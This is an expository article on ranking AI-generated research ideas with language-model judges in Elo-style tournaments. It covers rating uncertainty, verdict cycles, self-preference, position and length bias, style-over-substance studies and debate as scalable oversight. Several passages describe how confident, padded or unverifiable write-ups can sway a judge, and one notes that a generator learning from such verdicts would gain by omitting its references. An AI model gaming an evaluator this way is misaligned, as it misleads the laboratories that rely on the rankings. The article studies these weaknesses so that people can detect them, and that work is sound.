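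*Robin* gave each of its 30 drugs about 20 matches, so the second row applies to it. Suppose the true ratings of 30 ideas are evenly spread over 400 points, which puts neighbours about 14 points apart. After 20 matches each, the ranking would order two neighbours correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and would put the best idea above the tenth-best about 87% of the time. The ranking would be useful for separating the top from the bottom but not for deciding between third and sixth place.

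If all 30 ideas were equally good and the judge decided each match by coin toss, the top idea would still have a rating of about 1,360 and the bottom one about 1,040. A top rating of 1,360 is therefore no evidence of quality in a pool of this size with this many matches.

Ratings are much easier to trust when the competitors differ widely in strength. The judges that Tang and colleagues rated were nearly 1,200 points apart from best to worst, and a ranking based on a random 10% of the results had a correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking. Ideas from one model on one topic, with the obvious failures removed, will probably be much closer in strength.

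A simple way to show the uncertainty is to draw a new set of matches at random from the old one, allowing repeats, refit the ratings, and repeat this a thousand times, counting how often each idea comes first or makes the top five. Knowing that an idea made the top five in 60% of refits is more useful to a laboratory than knowing that its rating is 1,312.

### Comparing pools and clusters

If both ideas in a match use the same K, an Elo update adds to the winner's rating exactly what it subtracts from the loser's. If every idea also enters at 1,200, the pool's average stays at 1,200, even if refinement improves every idea. The top rating can rise when no idea improves, because weak new ideas enter with 1,200 points each and lose some of them to the leaders.

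For the same reason, a rating of 1,350 in Monday's pool may mean something different from 1,350 in Tuesday's. To compare the pools, a designer can enter the same few ideas in both, with the same judge and criteria. If these shared ideas average 1,250 on Monday and 1,100 on Tuesday, Tuesday's pool is about 150 points stronger, so an idea rated 1,300 there corresponds to 1,450 on Monday's scale. A single shared idea isn't enough, since its rating could easily be off by 78 points in each pool.

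A similar problem can occur inside one tournament that mostly pairs similar ideas, as Co-Scientist's does. If ten fungus explanations and ten clock explanations were compared only within their own groups, each group would average 1,200, regardless of quality. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) shows that ratings are unique only if a chain of matches links every player to every other. No match links the two groups in the example, so their ratings cannot be compared.

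A few matches between the groups link them only weakly. With four matches between evenly matched ideas, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of at least 174 points, no matter how many matches the ideas play within their own group. Fifty such matches would lower that minimum to about 49 points.

Elo is particularly slow here. If the clock ideas are really 200 points better, a rough calculation with K at 32 suggests that the ratings need nearly 90 matches between the groups to show half of the gap. Each match moves points between only two ideas, and the other 18 change only through later matches. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this delay by using all the same matches together, which is another reason to refit before publishing a list.

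### When the verdicts go in a circle

All of these methods place ideas on a single line. A judge's verdicts may not fit on one. Suppose the wheat judge has these impressions of three of the ideas, on a scale of one to ten:

| Idea | Plausibility | Ease of testing | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faster respiration | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| B: shorter grain filling | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| C: root fungus | 5 | 4 | 7 |

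The judge decides each match on the criterion where the two ideas differ most. Idea A beats B on plausibility, B beats C on ease of testing, and C beats A on novelty. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. A judge that added up each idea's marks would have ranked B first with 18, A second with 17 and C third with 16.

Suppose a judge prefers idea A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each pair plays once, every idea has one win and one loss, so the Bradley-Terry model rates all three at 1,200 and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match, even if the judge would always repeat the same verdicts. If some pairs play more often than others, the ranking depends on the schedule. For example, suppose the favourite in each pair wins 75% of the time. If A and C never play each other, the ratings settle at about 1,391 for A, 1,200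 for B and 1,009 for C. If A and B never play each other instead, the same judge's verdicts put A last at about 1,009, behind B at 1,391 and C at 1,200.

Hamilton and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Whenever the win probabilities don't fit a single line, at least two schedules lead to different final Elo ratings. Each schedule, if it stays fixed and connects all the players, has exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected. The ratings can therefore look settled and still depend on who played whom. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this dependence also explains why ratings may never settle when a system picks opponents by their current rating.

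The problem can occur without a cycle. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Elo curve implies that A beats C 90% of the time. If A actually beats C 80% of the time, the ratings depend on the schedule.

#### How often judges contradict themselves

A judge that picks winners at random produces a cycle in 25% of sets of three, which gives a baseline for the measurements below. Xu and colleagues found cycles in 4 to 8.5% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and in 21 to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three chatbots were close in quality. Newer models also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions.

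Position bias accounts for some of the cycles. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17 to 44%, compared with picking an order at random. Some cycles remained even when the order did not affect any of the three verdicts. Letting the judge declare ties or reason step by step increased the number of cycles, while a checklist of criteria reduced it slightly.

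Cycles also tend to cluster. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Cycles were rare overall, but for one judge and one criterion, 66.7% of the documents had at least one. A cycle rate of about 2% would be enough to produce that figure, because eight summaries form 56 sets of three. Reversing verdicts to remove the cycles improved the ranking for only one of the four judges. The study recommends using cycles to find the documents on which a judge is unreliable, and a tournament designer could use them to find groups of ideas that a judge compares unreliably.

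*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) used the coefficient of consistency, a measure from classical statistics. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. In a large pool, it is about 1 minus four times the cycle rate, so a rate of 5% gives roughly 0.8. The measure needs no extra matches, since a program can check every set of three ideas that have all played each other for cycles. A tournament like Robin's, which compared 300 of 435 pairs, has about 1,330 such sets. With 200 ideas and 500 random matches, there would be only about 20, too few for a useful estimate.

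Pokharel and colleagues applied this to three small language models that compared pairs of homeless households applying for housing and pairs of emergency department patients. As the pool grew, the share of sets of three that formed cycles stayed about the same. This contradicts the assumption that cycles come only from close calls. If they did, the share should fall, because most sets of three in a larger pool would contain clear differences. The share did fall in the researchers' simulation based on a Bradley-Terry model. Larger and newer language models may behave differently.

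The study also found that Llama was the most consistent of the three judges, with the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen was the most stable, producing the most similar rankings when the researchers ran the whole procedure twice. A designer should therefore both count cycles and repeat the tournament.

#### Several rankings in one judge

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether cycles are just noise around one ranking. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If there were a single ranking with noise, and A beat B 60% of the time and B beat C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even within a single prompt wording and order.

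The researchers then fitted a model in which each verdict comes from one of several internally consistent rankings. It often predicted unseen verdicts better than a single ranking did, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The gain was small or absent for jokes and populations, and one ranking was enough for some combinations of model and task. Nobody has yet independently confirmed that the fitted rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

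This is consistent with the wheat example, where a judge that favors plausibility in one match and novelty in the next would look like a mixture of judges. But the mixture can also come from confusion. When one model compared 50 cities by population, two of its fitted rankings placed Denver third and its main one placed it 41st, and a difference in values can't explain that gap.

None of these studies used research ideas, so each designer has to measure the cycle rate in their own idea tournament. A high rate is a good reason to keep the results for each criterion separate, so that the laboratory decides how much weight to give novelty and the weight doesn't depend on which difference stood out in a match.

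### Noise and bias

More matches average out a judge's random mistakes (noise) but not its consistent ones (bias). Suppose a padded write-up gives an idea an advantage of 100 Elo points, so that it wins 64% of its matches against equally good ideas. Its rating would be 100 points too high, give or take 78 points after 20 matches and 8 points after 2,000.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. When Robin's judge saw the same pair of drug proposals again, it chose the same one 88% of the time, compared with 61% for human experts. Its choices are less noisy, but it will also repeat most of its mistakes, so running the same match again adds little information.

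Tang and colleagues found a bias that their stability checks could not have revealed. They ranked 21 judges on finding the flaw in one of two conversations written by GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 itself ranked second. The ranking hardly changed when they used fewer results or another rating algorithm. But when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges stayed almost the same.

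The researchers found the bias by changing the material, and no calculation on the original results could have revealed it. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures have the same limit and can't detect a perfectly consistent bias. For example, a judge that always picked the longer write-up would produce no cycles and the same ranking in every run.

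## Choosing a judge and checking it against experts

Match results can't reveal a consistent bias in the judge, so the designer has to choose the judge carefully and compare its verdicts with those of experts in the field.

### Which model

Models that write well are not always good judges. When Tang and colleagues tested 21 models as judges, Claude Opus 4.7, then the flagship Claude model, ranked below Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, beat several leading commercial models. A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the turn with the planted flaw and named the type of flaw, so lucky guesses rarely counted.

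Tang and colleagues tried to improve Opus 4.7's judging with four revised prompts, which added hints about the flaws, an explicit comparison, decision rules or step-by-step reasoning. None made it as good a judge as Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6. They advise changing the model rather than tuning the prompt.

Price is seldom a good reason to settle for a weak judge. Gemma cost $0.0023 per match in these tests, or about $1.15 for 500 matches. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost over ten times as much, which is still very little compared with the cost of a season in a growth chamber. Research proposals may be longer than the conversations in these tests, but the added cost would hardly change the comparison.

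A leaderboard like this can only suggest which models to try, because a judge's accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. The judge that Si and colleagues chose for its accuracy on conference papers agreed with human reviewers of research ideas only 53.3% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with them 45.0% of the time when comparing ideas and 50.0% when scoring them. The reviewing agent from AI Scientist, an early system that wrote whole papers, agreed 43.3% of the time. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 60. If the test set was that small, each has a standard error of about 6 points, and the test can't distinguish the judges from one another or from guessing.

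### The generator's own model or another one

Of the three published systems, only Robin uses models from different companies as its generator and judge. The main worry about using the same model for both is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text.

Self-preference can directly distort a ranking when the pool contains ideas from different authors. Co-Scientist lets scientists enter their own ideas, which a Gemini judge then compares with Gemini's. Gottweis and colleagues also used Co-Scientist's Elo ratings to compare its output on 15 research goals with that of OpenAI and DeepSeek models and with experts' own best guesses. Co-Scientist eventually rated well above the other models, but self-preference could account for some of its lead.

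If one model wrote every idea in the pool, the judge can't favour an idea merely for being its own. But if that model is also the judge, it may miss its own mistakes. For example, if it wrongly believes that a certain gene controls the leaf pores, it may build idea D on that belief and later find D convincing.

The rank changes that Tang and colleagues found when they switched generators are probably of this second kind. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked higher as a judge when they had written the test conversations, which Tang and colleagues call self-preference. But the same model wrote both conversations in every pair, so neither judge could have gained by favoring its own text over another model's. More likely, each judge did better because it applied the same standard for what counts as a flaw as it had when generating the conversations.

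A judge from another company is therefore a sensible default and is easy to arrange, but it won't catch an error that both models learned from the same literature.

### Which criteria

A prompt tells the model what the laboratory wants, though it may not make the model a much better judge. Scientists can easily read and change written criteria like Co-Scientist's. If the prompt is instead derived from experts' choices, like Robin's, the experts don't have to write criteria, but the judge then depends on their preferences.

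The experts and the judge should get the same question and criteria, or the check will partly measure the difference between their instructions. For example, the reviewers in the Stanford study gave feasibility almost no weight in their overall scores, while Robin's prompt puts evidence and safety first. A judge with that prompt would often disagree with those reviewers even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

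### Plain comparison or simulated debate

A simulated debate may reveal a weakness that a plain comparison would miss, but it takes more compute and can favour the idea that is easier to argue for.

In Google's tests, the debate prompt improved rankings and reduced position bias, the tendency to favour an idea because of where it appears. The *Nature* article gives no figures for either gain and refers readers to the supplement. Without figures, the result supports trying a debate but doesn't show that it is worth the extra computation.

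Other evidence on longer deliberation is mixed. Si and colleagues found no significant gain from step-by-step reasoning, and Xu and colleagues found that it made cycles more common. Tang and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.7 did badly because it reasoned too little. It used about 550 tokens (word fragments) per match, compared with about 1,700 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but many mediocre judges used 7,000 to 10,000.

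How the designer asks the judge to evaluate answers can matter more than which model is the judge. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the facts of 988 real cases, such as scientific studies and accidents, with the conclusions removed. The models proposed hypotheses, and a judge ranked the models in two ways: by comparing their hypotheses in pairs and by scoring each hypothesis from 1 to 5.

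The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between the same judge's rankings by comparison and by scoring was 0.52 to 0.82, depending on the field. When a second model repeated the comparisons, tau between the two judges' rankings was 0.75 to 0.90. In one version of the test, the hypotheses extracted from the original human reports ranked eighth of 31 entries by comparison and first by scoring.

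### Both presentation orders

Suppose a judge would choose D over A 60% of the time if order made no difference, but being listed first adds 15 percentage points to an idea's chance of winning. D then wins 75% of the time when it is listed first and 45% when it is listed second. A program that always lists the newer idea first would give every new idea an advantage. Choosing the order at random turns this bias into noise, and running each match in both orders and averaging the results cancels it.

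Judging each match in both orders doubles the number of judgments. In a large pool, it may be better to randomize the order and give each idea twice as many opponents, then use both orders for the top ideas, where close matches are common and order is most likely to decide the winner. Zhong and colleagues ran every match in both orders and treated a verdict as consistent only if the same contestant won both times. In a tournament, if the winner changes with the order, the match is best recorded as a tie.

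Google's tests indicate that position bias depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a figure from another system is a poor guide. A designer can measure the bias by running about 100 pairs in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Some verdicts change even when the input doesn't, so this count needs a baseline from repeats in the same order. Robin's judge changed its verdict in 12% of identical repeats. If it changed 20% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, only about 8 percentage points would be due to position.

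### One judge or several

Combining several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pick the better idea 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right 72% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 65% of the time, at three times the cost.

In tests by Zhong and colleagues, two judges from different model families gave the same verdict in 66.3% of matches, counting ties as a third possible verdict. They disagreed often enough for a second judge to add information. The disagreements also help the laboratory decide which pairs its experts should read. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have learned the same preference for a certain kind of proposal.

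### Robin's judge and the experts behind its prompt

When FutureHouse compared *Robin*'s drug judge with experts, an average of 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. Two random top tens from a pool of 30 would share 3.3 on average. The judge and the experts could still have disagreed about the order within the top ten, which matters because the laboratory tested only five drugs in the first round.

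This may not have been an independent check, because the judge's prompt came from experts' comparisons of Robin's drugs. The preprint doesn't report how many experts took part, or whether the check used different people or pairs. If it used the same people and pairs, the 7.25 measures how well the prompt fits the comparisons it was based on, and the figure could be lower for a new disease.

The overlap is probably at least partly real, though. The prompt consists of general criteria and names no drugs, so the judge couldn't have copied the experts' answers from it. An independent test would be easy to arrange. FutureHouse also had Robin propose drugs for ten other diseases, and new experts could compare those drugs without seeing the judge's choices.

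The judge also repeated its own choices more often than the experts did (88% against 61%), but that doesn't make it more accurate. Si and colleagues warn that replacing human reviewers with a model may mean "trading variance for bias." The model's verdicts vary less, but they may depend on features unrelated to merit.

### Co-Scientist: 11 goals and four model judges

Seven biomedical experts wrote the 15 research goals for Google's comparison of Co-Scientist with other models. For 11 of these goals, the expert who wrote the goal ranked answers from Co-Scientist, two Gemini 2.0 models and OpenAI's o1 without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. It also had the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

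Random ranking would give each system an average rank of 2.5. Over 11 goals, that average has a standard error of about 0.34, so 2.36 is well within the range of chance. If the experts had ranked the answers at random without ties, the best-ranked of the four systems would typically have averaged about 2.1. It would take roughly 270 goals to clearly distinguish a true average of 2.36 from 2.5.

Gottweis and colleagues then had four language models rank the answers for all 15 goals. Two were Gemini models and two were OpenAI models, and all four preferred Co-Scientist. A bias towards their own company's models can't fully explain this, because the OpenAI judges also ranked Co-Scientist above OpenAI's models. Co-Scientist's hypotheses may have been better, or all four judges may have ranked its answers higher for something that matters less to experts. The expert study is too small to show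 which, and Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions will require further studies.

The experts and the models compared whole systems, so neither comparison tested how the tournament ranked ideas within a single run. To check that ranking, experts would have to compare highly rated ideas with lower-rated ones from the same pool, without seeing the ratings.

### Stanford: two shortlists from one pool

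The Stanford study comes closer to such a check, because the ranker and the first author each picked 49 ideas from the same pool. Their lists shared 17 ideas, which is poor for a ranker meant to replace a person but far better than chance. If both chose freely from about 200 ideas per topic, two random lists would share only about two.

Reviewers who didn't know how the ideas had been chosen preferred the researcher's list on every criterion. Its average overall score was 5.32 out of 10, compared with 4.83 for the ranker's list. The gap comes entirely from the 32 ideas on each list that weren't on the other, where the researcher's choices scored about 0.75 points higher.

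The ranker evidently found some of the ideas a specialist would pick, but the specialist found others that reviewers liked better. There was only one specialist, though, who works in the same field as the reviewers and may share their tastes. The model also dates from 2024, so we can't infer much about current judges from the size of the gap.

### Agreement on systems and agreement on ideas

Zhong and colleagues ran a much larger expert check in July 2026. Experts in finance, social science and biomedicine made 1,500 comparisons between hypotheses from 16 models, without knowing which model had written which. The judge compared the same hypotheses. The experts' and the judge's overall rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means they put about 95% of model pairs in the same order.

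This agreement is impressive, but it is about how models rank, and a leaderboard averages out most mistakes in single matches. Suppose experts always prefer one system's hypotheses to another's, and the judge agrees with them 60% of the time. The judge is not much better than a coin toss in a single case, but over 100 cases it would put the right system ahead about 97% of the time.

The comparison between the two model judges shows the same gap in real data. Their ratings of the systems had a rank correlation of 0.92, and changing the judge moved a system by only 1.2 places on average. Yet the judges disagreed on about a third of single matches. The table includes the three fields in which experts also took part:

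| Field | Experts and judge: tau for the order of systems | Two judges: tau for the order of systems | Two judges: same verdict in a single match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.97 | 0.83 | 68.1% |
| Social science | 0.85 | 0.90 | 66.8% |
| Biomedicine | 0.53 | 0.75 | 63.3% |

In biomedicine, even the order of systems was uncertain. A tau of 0.53 means the experts and the judge disagreed on about 28 of the 120 pairs of systems. They agreed on the top three, but the experts ranked Qwen 3.6 Plus sixth and the judge ranked it fifteenth.

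The judge may not account for all of this. The experts' win rates in biomedicine look like simple fractions, such as 10 out of 11 or 1 out of 17, which suggests only a dozen or so decisive comparisons per system. A win rate based on 12 comparisons has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, so the experts' ranking would be unreliable. Zhong and colleagues attribute the result to "interdisciplinary noise" in their main text, but they say in an appendix that their analysis doesn't isolate the cause. The biomedical result is still a reason not to rely on the overall 0.90 when building a biomedical tournament.

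### How far experts agree with one another

Disagreement among experts limits how closely a judge can match them. The two groups of Stanford reviewers agreed only 56.1% of the time, although they were experienced researchers who spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024. Conference reviewers see the results of a finished project, which probably makes papers easier to judge than untested ideas.

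The 61% repeat rate of Robin's experts also limits how often any judge could agree with them. If an expert picks their usual favourite in a pair with probability p, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 61% when p is about 0.73. A judge that always picked the expert's usual favourite would therefore match a single verdict only about 73% of the time. The limit is lower if some pairs are easy and others are toss-ups.

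An agreement rate of 60% could therefore be poor or close to the maximum, depending on how often the experts agree with each other. A useful check has at least two experts judge each pair independently, and reports their agreement with each other alongside their agreement with the judge. It also needs enough pairs. With 100 pairs, an observed agreement of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the range extends down to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. If reading two proposals takes twice as long as one Stanford review, 100 pairs would take each expert more than 100 hours.

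The fairest test of a judge uses pairs on which several experts independently agree, because a judge that gets many of these wrong is probably missing something that specialists can see. Most of these pairs will be easy, however. Experts may be as divided as the judges over two strong ideas near the top of the ranking, and a judge that disagrees with one expert may still have picked the idea that works.

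## Testing whether presentation decides the matches

Suppose the plant scientists ask a language model to improve D's page. The new page is twice as long, gives exact temperature settings for the growth chambers, replaces "may" with "will", and calls the leaf-pore explanation "a circadian gating framework". The hypothesis and the experiment stay the same. If D now wins more matches, the extra wins come from its presentation.

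Each change could help D. A longer page has more room to address every criterion in the judge's prompt, and exact settings suggest planning. Confident wording hides the uncertain steps, and a fashionable term makes the idea resemble recent successful papers. The model might also add that nobody has measured this before. A judge without a search tool can't check that claim, so it may count in D's favour even if it is false.

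### What experts and judges chose in Ideation Arena

*Ideation Arena*, published in August 2026, collected more than 6,000 expert comparisons of AI-written research ideas. For each of 2,191 published computer-science papers, the researchers gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of the works that the paper cites, but not the paper itself. The systems had to propose a new method from this material without searching for more. The 24 entrants were 14 language models and five research agents, with each agent entered on two different models.

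A group of 105 active computer-science researchers compared these proposals in pairs without knowing which system had written each one. They voted on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in. They could also declare a tie or call both ideas bad. The Bradley-Terry ratings for overall quality ranged from 1,294 for GPT-5.1 down to 675 for MOOSE-Chem, an agent designed for chemistry and run on GPT-4o.

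The researchers then had 14 language models judge the same pairs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, matching 72.6% of the experts' votes on overall quality. Guessing would match 50.6% because of ties. Most of the other models scored in the low to mid 60s. GPT-5.1 wrote the ideas that experts liked best but matched only 64.3% of their votes. The judges did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%.

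It is hard to say how close 72.6% is to the best possible result. Two experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, which would limit any judge to about 68% under the calculation applied earlier to Robin's experts. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. This suggests the experts were more consistent than the 56.8% implies.

To study length, the researchers looked at pairs from systems with ratings no more than 100 points apart. Experts preferred the longer proposal 52.8% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the criterion:

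| Criterion | Experts chose the longer proposal | Model judges chose the longer proposal | Correlation of the experts' ranking before and after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% | 0.84 |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% | 0.85 |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% | 0.79 |
| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% | 0.88 |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% | 0.75 |

On overall quality, the longer proposal has an advantage equivalent to about 40 Elo points with the experts and about 62 with the judges.

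The last column comes from adding the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry model and ranking the systems again. With 24 systems, correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 correspond to typical shifts of three to five places, so a team choosing a system from this leaderboard could easily choose differently after the adjustment.

However, the adjustment treats padding and substance alike, so if some systems write longer proposals because they have thought of more, it also removes some of the credit they deserve.

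### When detail is a sign of merit

A judge that prefers the more detailed proposal may be right. An author who writes out a sampling schedule has to notice that the leaf pores need measuring at night, and detail and clear writing both make mistakes easier for a reader to find. Experts in *Ideation Arena* also favoured longer proposals, and the low-rated proposals that the researchers examined had gaps that would keep a laboratory from starting work. Some read like abstracts, some used general terms without defining them, and some never analysed the problem.

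The study also found that systems rated highly for specificity were rated highly for overall quality. This is useful to someone choosing a system, since experts would rather pursue ideas from the systems that write concrete proposals. But it doesn't show that adding detail makes an idea better, or even that it makes experts like the idea more. A more capable model may produce better ideas and also write in more detail, which would create the correlation even if experts ignored detail.

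The ratings for all five criteria had correlations above 0.95 with one another, so the data can hardly distinguish specificity from the other four. The same expert also voted on every criterion for a pair, so a good general impression could have influenced all five votes. The correlation is between systems, so it doesn't show that a single system's more detailed ideas are its better ones.

A strong model can now also make its ideas as precise as people's. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas behind 11,683 published papers with ideas that models wrote from the same background literature. GPT-5.4-mini rated from 0 to 3 how precisely each idea identified the mechanism or limit it was meant to address. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 2.60, about the same as the human ideas at 2.56, while the small model Qwen3-8B averaged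 1.76.

The ideas themselves still differed. For each main model, 47% to 64% of ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of human ideas. A judge that relied on precision would miss this difference.

### The same work, written differently

Researchers can separate presentation from merit by holding the idea fixed and changing only the write-up. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* did this with research ideas from 600 conference papers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 variants of each idea. Some changed only the style, for example by making the idea wordier, more visionary or more confident. Others changed the substance by adding useful information, removing the support for the idea or introducing a logical flaw. Two annotators checked 320 of the variants against their sources and found that 93% of the pairs had the same scientific substance and 91% seemed equally good.

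The style changes replaced an average of 4.6% of the ideas in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top 30. In a harder test, four general-purpose models each scored a sound idea in plain language and a weak one in persuasive language. On average, they gave the sound idea the higher score 55.4% of the time. A tie counted as a failure, so a judge could do much worse than guessing. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 1% of the time. Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style raised the average only to 57.1%.

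These judges scored each idea separately, and none was a leading commercial model, so the figures may not apply to a tournament with a stronger judge. But the range from 1% to 94% shows that designers need to test the judge they use.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested newer models, though on whole papers. Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident and a more hedged version of each of 504 conference submissions, under rules to preserve their content, length and structure. Six models then reviewed each version separately. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.

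Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version. Yet its scores for the original papers matched human reviewers' scores better than any other model's did. So a judge can agree well with experts and still have a large bias that only shows when the papers are rewritten.

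Most of the effect came from hedging. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered the scores given by all three models tested. In an idea tournament, a generator that accurately reports its uncertainty could therefore lose to one that doesn't.

Some of this penalty may be reasonable. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. A paper with that many reservations makes a weaker claim, even if its data are the same.

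Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied the range and sophistication of the vocabulary by imitating native and non-native academic English, which made little difference to the scores. Neither experiment tested fashionable technical terms on their own, so their effect on a judge is still unknown.

Rewriting can raise a score even when it damages the content. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a language model rewrote 60 conference papers, and AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 on average. The model's additions were mostly interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

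Studies of persuasion on other tasks have found similar weaknesses. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven techniques, including flattery, appeals to authority and claims that most people agree, and found that they biased judges' scores. Research proposals rarely contain flattery, so ordinary explanations are more relevant here. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the text accompanying the answer. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. An idea generator writes a plausible explanation for every idea, and these explanations could mislead a judge even if they weren't written to persuade.

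### Claims the judge can't check

In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), a judge compared 26 pairs of research ideas. Both ideas in a pair developed the same early idea. One was the version its authors went on to carry out, summarised without its results, and the other was a language model's untested rewrite. The same model wrote up both.

The judge preferred the authors' version for novelty (19 pairs to 3) and excitement (21 to 4), but it preferred the rewrite for feasibility (16 to 8), even though the authors had shown their version was feasible by doing the work. The feasibility result could be due to chance with so few pairs, but it fits the judges' poor results on feasibility in *Ideation Arena*. The rewrites were longer, averaging 641 words to the authors' 504. Overall, the judge chose the untested rewrite in 10 of the 26 pairs.

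In a smaller pilot, the judge penalized a proposal for citing earlier work that had already reported the proposal's main hypothesis. The citation was the judge's only source for this. A competing proposal made bolder claims without checking them and won on novelty. A generator that learned from such verdicts would do better by leaving out its references.

When Li and Chen gave the judge a search tool, the authors' lead on novelty shrank from 19–3 to 13–9. The search found recent work related to the authors' specific claims, but some of the rewrites' claims were too general for it to find anything related, so they went unchallenged. Li and Chen recommend recording such claims as unsupported. This would stop vague claims from winning by default, but it could also count against a new claim, which may have no related earlier work either. It would be safer to have a person read these claims before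 an idea loses a match because of them.

### Does debate help?

A debate could expose claims that a judge would otherwise accept. Co-Scientist simulates a debate before comparing its leading ideas, and there is good evidence that debate can help when a question has a known answer.

In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a text that they could read and quote but the judge couldn't see. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several arguments for each turn and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, so persuasion and truth need not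 conflict.

Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics and logic problems.

A match between research ideas is closer to the second situation. In Co-Scientist, one model simulates the whole debate, so no debater has evidence that the judge lacks. More importantly, no existing passage shows that D is true, whereas in the reading tests the debater with the right answer could quote a text that supported it. With an open hypothesis, the advantage may go to the idea with more published support, such as A, or to the one that is easier to defend.

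Debate may still help with the parts of a proposal that someone can check. If D's experiment has no control group, a critic can point this out and the judge can confirm it by reading the plan. But the debate can't determine whether warm nights disturb the plant's clock. Debate's success on questions with known answers therefore supports using it to find flaws, but is much weaker evidence that it can pick the true hypothesis. A designer can measure how much debate helps find flaws by planting some in proposals and counting how often the judge finds them with and without a debate.

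### Four tests to run on a tournament

#### Rewrite the same ideas

A useful test starts with about 20 ideas from different parts of the ranking. A model other than the judge writes several versions of each, such as a longer one, a more confident one and a more hedged one. It also writes a plain paraphrase as a control, because any rewording can change some verdicts. Someone who hasn't seen the results then checks that every version has the same hypothesis, evidence and experiment. Each version plays the same opponents as the original, and the judge sees each pair in both orders.

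The following numbers are invented. A group rewrites 20 ideas in a more confident and detailed style and enters each version in 20 matches. The originals win 200 of their 400 matches, or 50%, and the rewrites win 260, or 65%. A win rate of p corresponds to a rating advantage of:

400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 50% corresponds to a gap of 0 Elo points, and a win rate of 65% to a gap of about 108. The rewrites have therefore gained about 108 points with the same ideas. In the earlier example of 30 ideas spread evenly over 400 points, that gain would move an idea past about seven others. If the plain paraphrases won 52% of their matches, they would gain about 14 points, and the new style would account for only about 94 of the 108.

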